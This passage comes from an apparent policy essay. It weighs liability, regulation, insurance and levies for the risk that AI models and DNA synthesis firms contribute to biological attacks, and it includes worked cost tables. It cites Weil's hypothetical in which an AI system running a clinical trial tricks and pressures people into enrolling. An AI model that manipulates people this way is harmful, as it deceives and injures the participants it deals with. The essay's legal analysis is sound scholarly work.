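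Shavell also uses the activity level to explain why the law applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities. These activities are easy to identify and impose a real risk on people leading ordinary lives. The release of a leading AI model is easy to identify, and people cannot reasonably avoid a pandemic by changing their daily habits. Whether such a release adds enough risk remains in dispute.

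DNA synthesis also fits the description, because the price of DNA before AI did not include the 150 of harm that remained in the example even with the best precautions. A critic who relies on the activity level therefore has an argument against both industries, although the increase of 200 comes from AI.

### What fairness adds

Some people would consider the arrangement unfair even if it were perfectly efficient. Calabresi allowed for this objection by treating fairness as a limit on reducing costs, though he never defined that limit precisely. Shavell conceded that moral ideas about the law have, to an important extent, "a life of their own". A cost comparison can show what a fair rule would cost, but not whether the rule is worth it.

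Shavell mentions one such idea, from the legal scholar George Fletcher, who justified strict liability where one party imposes a risk that the other does not impose in return. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but a bystander creates no comparable danger for an AI company. On this view, the company is liable to a bystander it harms even if it was careful. The same is true of a synthesis firm, which also profits from a product that could harm strangers. Fletcher's principle therefore gives the public a claim against both industries and leaves the synthesis firm little ground to object to having to screen.

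The synthesis firm has a stronger complaint about costs that AI adds. If it must spend an extra 10 to keep up with AI design tools, it is paying for a change it did not make and may not profit from. The distributor of the ordinary chemical has an even stronger complaint, because it would have no duty at all without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should share the costs of misuse because they share the profits, and this principle applies directly to both complaints.

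How much weight these complaints deserve depends on what someone wants to do about them. If unfairness were enough to block a rule, Congress might refuse to require screening because synthesis firms did not make the AI models. At an expected harm of 1,000, that would leave only the model safeguard and raise the total cost from 430 to 760. Synthesis firms would save 20, while possible victims, who have the strongest claim to fair treatment, would face another 350 of expected harm. A fairness constraint that applied only to who pays would add far less to the total cost, because synthesis firms could do the screening while someone else paid for it.

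## Assigning the duty and the bill separately

The party that takes a precaution need not be the one that pays for it. In the railway example, when the railway was liable for burnt crops, it paid the farmer 25 to move them. A legislature can similarly require DNA synthesis firms to screen orders and have AI developers, taxpayers or customers pay for the screening.

There are two bills to assign, one for precautions and one for the harm they don't prevent. In the worked example, where expected harm was 1,000, precautions cost 80 and the remaining harm was 350. Levies and subsidies can change who pays for precautions. Liability shifts the cost of the remaining harm from the victims to whichever company the courts hold responsible, and the prospect of paying gives that company a reason to take care.

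### Choosing between liability and regulation

A government can tell a company in advance what precautions to take, or it can let victims sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

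On information alone, the case for liability over fixed rules is stronger for AI developers than for material suppliers, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. A rule written for this year's models may also suit next year's badly, whereas liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. Screening by suppliers is a more settled practice, and a government laboratory can test a screening tool by sending it sample sequences. Officials may also know more about current threats than a small synthesis firm does.

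The limited ability of AI developers and synthesis firms to pay damages favours regulating both. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. A major pandemic could cost many times that. A company with $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for a twentieth of it, and a synthesis firm with $1 billion could pay for one ten-thousandth. Both are judgment-proof against a catastrophe, so the threat of damages gives them too little reason to prevent one.

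AI developers are more likely than DNA suppliers to escape a lawsuit. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Police would investigate a biological attack much more thoroughly, but they might still not learn which model the attacker had used, especially if he ran an open-weight model on his own computer. A DNA order is easier to trace, at least where NSTM-6 requires suppliers to keep records.

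Courts spend little until someone sues, whereas a government has to pay inspectors every year. This favours liability for the tens of thousands of sites that handle hazardous chemicals, since hardly any will ever play a part in an attack. The cost difference matters much less for a few leading AI developers and about 200 makers of gene-length DNA. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases (civil claims for injury) reaches the victims. Under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, about 85% does.

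For weapons that could kill thousands, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit matter most, and both favour regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would also choose regulation over liability for advanced AI if they had to pick one, and would use lawsuits to fill the gaps. One of those colleagues, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argued in a 2024 newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he now writes that they are emerging and that regulation is urgent.

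Three states have started to regulate developers. The Paypers, a trade publication, summarises the California and New York laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

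None of the three laws makes developers pay for DNA screening. The laws could still affect lawsuits, because courts often treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance helps a company's defence but does not normally guarantee success.

### Making developers pay however careful they were

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rely mainly on strict liability. Because he accepts that no company could pay for a catastrophe, he would charge developers earlier, through punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that suggest something far worse could have happened.

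In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A large developer could pay the total of $2.01 billion.

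American courts would resist such an award. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times the compensation. This one would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. The risk is also hard to estimate. If the jury had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, each plaintiff would receive $2 million instead, and nobody could show which estimate was right. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and that a jury can do so after seeing how the system failed.

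The best objection is that near misses may be too rare. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if developers can be confident of avoiding them. Suppose only one in ten deployments with this level of risk leads to a successful lawsuit. Developers would then pay an average of $200 million in punitive damages per deployment, although each imposed $2 billion of expected harm. A court would have to award $20 billion in the one successful case to make up the difference. Weapons plots make this problem worse, because a plot that fails may injure nobody, leaving no plaintiff.

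In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would cover general-purpose models capable of causing such harm, from companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. If several such companies had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. A company that released an open-weight model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified versions.

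One argument for the bill, made in the Future of Life Institute's summary of it, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the company has access to its design and testing records. Strict liability removes the need to prove it.

But the bill applies to the harms that developers are least able to pay for, and it doesn't require insurance. A large developer could pay for an attack that caused $5 billion of harm, but not for a pandemic. The bill also leaves out near misses and most specialised biology tools, which are built for one kind of task and usually need far less computing power. An attack that killed 99 people and injured 400 would not count unless it also met the threshold for property or infrastructure.

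### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, largely because AI models bring benefits that their developers cannot charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Under negligence, a court would ask whether offering the lessons was reasonable.

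That argument is weaker for weapons, since few people have a lawful need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Ramakrishnan accepts that the ability to design new pathogens could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous, the usual ground for strict liability. But he thinks that category would be hard to define, and that strict liability would ignore the benefits of releasing a model with dangerous abilities. His main example is software security, where defenders can use the same model to fix flaws. Defenders gain less from a model that helps people make pathogens, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software update.

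His other argument concerns bankruptcy. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three sets of safeguards. The table shows the costs in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that a court would accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable care.

| Safeguards | Their cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
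|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic safeguards because it cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced safeguards if it is more than 60% confident that a court will accept them, which would free it from liability. Below that level of confidence, the basic safeguards are still cheaper.

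Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his belief that negligence liability would also give this developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive safeguards, which are best for society. If courts demanded the comprehensive set, complying would cost $200 million, while buying the basic set and risking bankruptcy would cost only $60 million, so the developer would go back to the basic set. A regulator could avoid this by blocking release until the developer has the comprehensive safeguards in place.

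Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a dangerous model, the activity-level problem described earlier. He argues that a court can treat the release itself as careless. He cites a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could take a similar view of a model that no available safeguard made acceptably safe.

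Ramakrishnan himself raises the most serious objection to negligence liability, which is that it can discourage testing. A developer that tests its model and finds that it could help with a weapon has created evidence for a future plaintiff, so its lawyers may prefer that it not run the test. Strict liability also gives companies reasons to hide harm. This is especially damaging for AI, because governments depend on developers for much of what they know about the risks. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors after some catastrophes, but doubts that these would be enough without regulation.

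### Shields, insurance and shared liability

Ball would protect developers from many of these lawsuits in return for outside oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over its users' misuse of a model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could withdraw a private body's licence for being too lax, and every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

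Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks, whose owners do not compensate the victims of customers' crimes. The comparison is imperfect because an electricity company cannot tell a burglar's electricity use from anyone else's, while the developer of a closed model can read a suspicious conversation and refuse to continue it. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing before Ball, warned that such a conditional shield gives companies little reason to do more than the standard requires. Safety practice could then stop improving while models become more capable. Ball would accept a weaker version in which full protection ended above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. That would suit weapons misuse better because large attacks would fall outside the shield.

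Insurance could make a developer pay for risk before any harm occurs. An insurer can charge a careless client more, inspect its safeguards or refuse to cover it. The danger is moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will cover their losses. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds that the insurer's influence is most likely to outweigh this danger when a specialised insurer covers a few large clients against catastrophes. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums according to what it finds.

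Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. He also favours clear and strict liability. When liability depends on proof of carelessness, an insurer can sometimes save money by helping its client hide evidence, which does nothing to prevent harm.

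The plan's main weakness is that the policies would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Trout estimates that a single company can insure at most about $20 billion, a five-hundredth of the cost of a $10 trillion pandemic. He expects insurers to demand premiums of more than 10% of the limit if they offer meaningful cover at all, so a $20 billion policy could cost over $2 billion a year. Deliberate attacks are also hard to price. Insurers failed to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001, and affordable terrorism cover then became so scarce that the American government had to intervene.

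In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman also proposes making competitors pay for harm that exceeds the responsible company's assets. Suppose an attack causes $300 billion of harm and the responsible developer has only $50 billion. If four other developers shared the remainder equally, each would owe $62.5 billion. Every developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others and push for common standards.

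The drawback is that a careful company would pay as much as a careless one for somebody else's mistake. A government could reduce this unfairness by basing each company's share on an independent safety rating. Competitors that watch each other's products may also start to agree on prices or release dates, so antitrust authorities would have to supervise the arrangement. Collecting from foreign developers, including those that publish open-weight models, would be difficult.

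### When a criminal comes between developer and victim

All these proposals have to account for the attacker's crime, which courts often treat as breaking the link between an earlier mistake and the harm. But van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to do so only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI developers would struggle to argue that the misuse of their models for biological weapons was unforeseeable after warning of the danger themselves. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings on grounds of public policy, and states may differ in how they treat AI developers.

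The same rules apply to a synthesis firm, which would probably find it harder to blame the criminal. It made a particular product for a particular customer, and courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. The table shows what victims could do under each proposal, assuming both companies contributed to the attack.

| Proposal | Could victims sue the developer? | Could they sue the synthesis firm? |
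|---|---|---|
| Weil | Plausibly, even if terrorists had modified an open-weight model | Yes, under existing law |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably, but the bill has no rule on criminal users, so a court would have to decide whether the model caused the harm | Not under the bill, but existing claims would remain |
| Ramakrishnan | Yes, if the developer was careless and the court recognised a duty to guard against misuse | Yes, if it was careless |
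| Ball | Not if it was certified, unless it had behaved very badly | Yes, because the shield covers only AI developers |
| Trout | That depends on the liability law, since insurance normally pays only when the client is liable | Not if the law made developers exclusively liable |
| Friedman | That also depends on the liability law; the other developers would pay only what the liable one could not | Yes, outside the developers' arrangement |

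Trout has argued elsewhere that developers alone should be liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, but it is unclear whether he would extend this to deliberate attacks. He also sees a growing consensus that developers are the least-cost avoiders. But he describes a comparison with the users and operators of AI, not with DNA suppliers, so it gives little support for excusing suppliers.

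Ball's shield would affect synthesis firms most. Suppose an attack causes $50 billion of harm after both a developer and a synthesis firm were careless. The developer could pay the whole amount, but the synthesis firm has only $1 billion in assets. Victims could recover everything from the developer without the shield, but at most $1 billion with it, and paying that would bankrupt the synthesis firm. The criticism that AI firms shift their risk onto other industries would then be partly right, although victims would bear most of the loss, $49 billion.

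The Future of Life Institute's bill could give synthesis firms less reason to screen orders by making them less likely to be sued. Victims could win against a rich developer without proving carelessness, so many might not bother to sue a smaller synthesis firm as well. The bill would let a developer that had paid recover part of the money from other developers, but it provides no such claim against suppliers.

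Existing law encourages victims to sue the richest company. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone injured through the use of Manus in the United States would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. A screening law enforced by fines would keep synthesis firms careful whichever company the victims sued.

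### Who pays for screening

Synthesis firms currently pay for screening and recover what they can from their customers. The price of DNA therefore includes the cost of selling it safely, and each firm has a reason to screen efficiently because it keeps whatever it saves. But AI developers pay none of the screening costs that AI adds, and careless rivals can still undercut careful firms.

Taxpayers already bear part of the cost through the government's work under NSTM-6 and through federal grants, which pay for much of the DNA that university laboratories buy. A larger subsidy could pay synthesis firms for each order they screen, but its effect would depend on the terms. Suppose a firm spends $10 screening each order and could reduce that to $4 with better software. If the government reimbursed its actual costs, the firm would gain nothing by switching. If the government paid a flat $10, the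 firm would keep the $6 it saved, but it could also save money by screening carelessly, so the government would need to test its screening regularly.

A subsidy would also help keep small firms in the market and make a mandate easier to pass. But taxpayers would cover a cost that AI companies helped create, and those companies' decisions about new models would not change.

AI developers could pay voluntarily, for example by funding free screening software. Philanthropists already support work on screening, but the open letter committed no AI company to pay. Each company has a reason to leave the expense to the others. If an improved tool cost $10 million and was worth $4 million to each of five developers, it would be worth $20 million to the group, but no developer would buy it alone. Friedman's shared liability would make the tool worth more to each developer, because any of them might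 have to help pay for an attack that the tool could have prevented.

A compulsory levy on AI developers to fund DNA screening would solve that problem, but no American law imposes one. The closest proposal here is Trout's suggestion that the government could insure developers against disasters too large for commercial insurers. It would charge each developer according to its risk and could spend the money on safety. The premiums would act as a tax on the harm that developers impose on others and do not now have to pay for.

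Weil doubts that anyone could set such a tax accurately. Officials can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide and estimate the damage it does, but they cannot easily measure how much one decision by an AI company adds to the chance of a catastrophe. A levy that only has to pay for screening is easier to set, because officials need to know only what screening costs. If developers had combined revenues of $100 billion, a levy of 0.3% would raise $300 million a year, roughly what RAND expects a European mandate to cost synthesis firms.

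A levy on revenue would be easy to collect but would do little to make AI models safer, since a developer would owe the same whether or not it had good safeguards. Trout makes a similar criticism of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. Lower rates for developers whose safeguards pass independent tests would give developers some reason to improve their safeguards. A levy would also miss foreign developers with no American revenue, even if people in the United States could download their models.

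The size of the levy should depend on its purpose. In the worked example, a levy of 10 would charge developers only for the screening costs that AI had added. A levy of 30 would also make them pay for screening that synthesis firms should have been doing anyway. The argument for charging developers the full cost of the customer check is stronger for the ordinary chemical in the earlier example.

Congress does not have to settle these questions before it requires screening, because the disputed 10 is small compared with the harm that screening prevents. It could make synthesis firms screen now, let them charge their customers, and add a levy later if AI turns out to make screening much more expensive.
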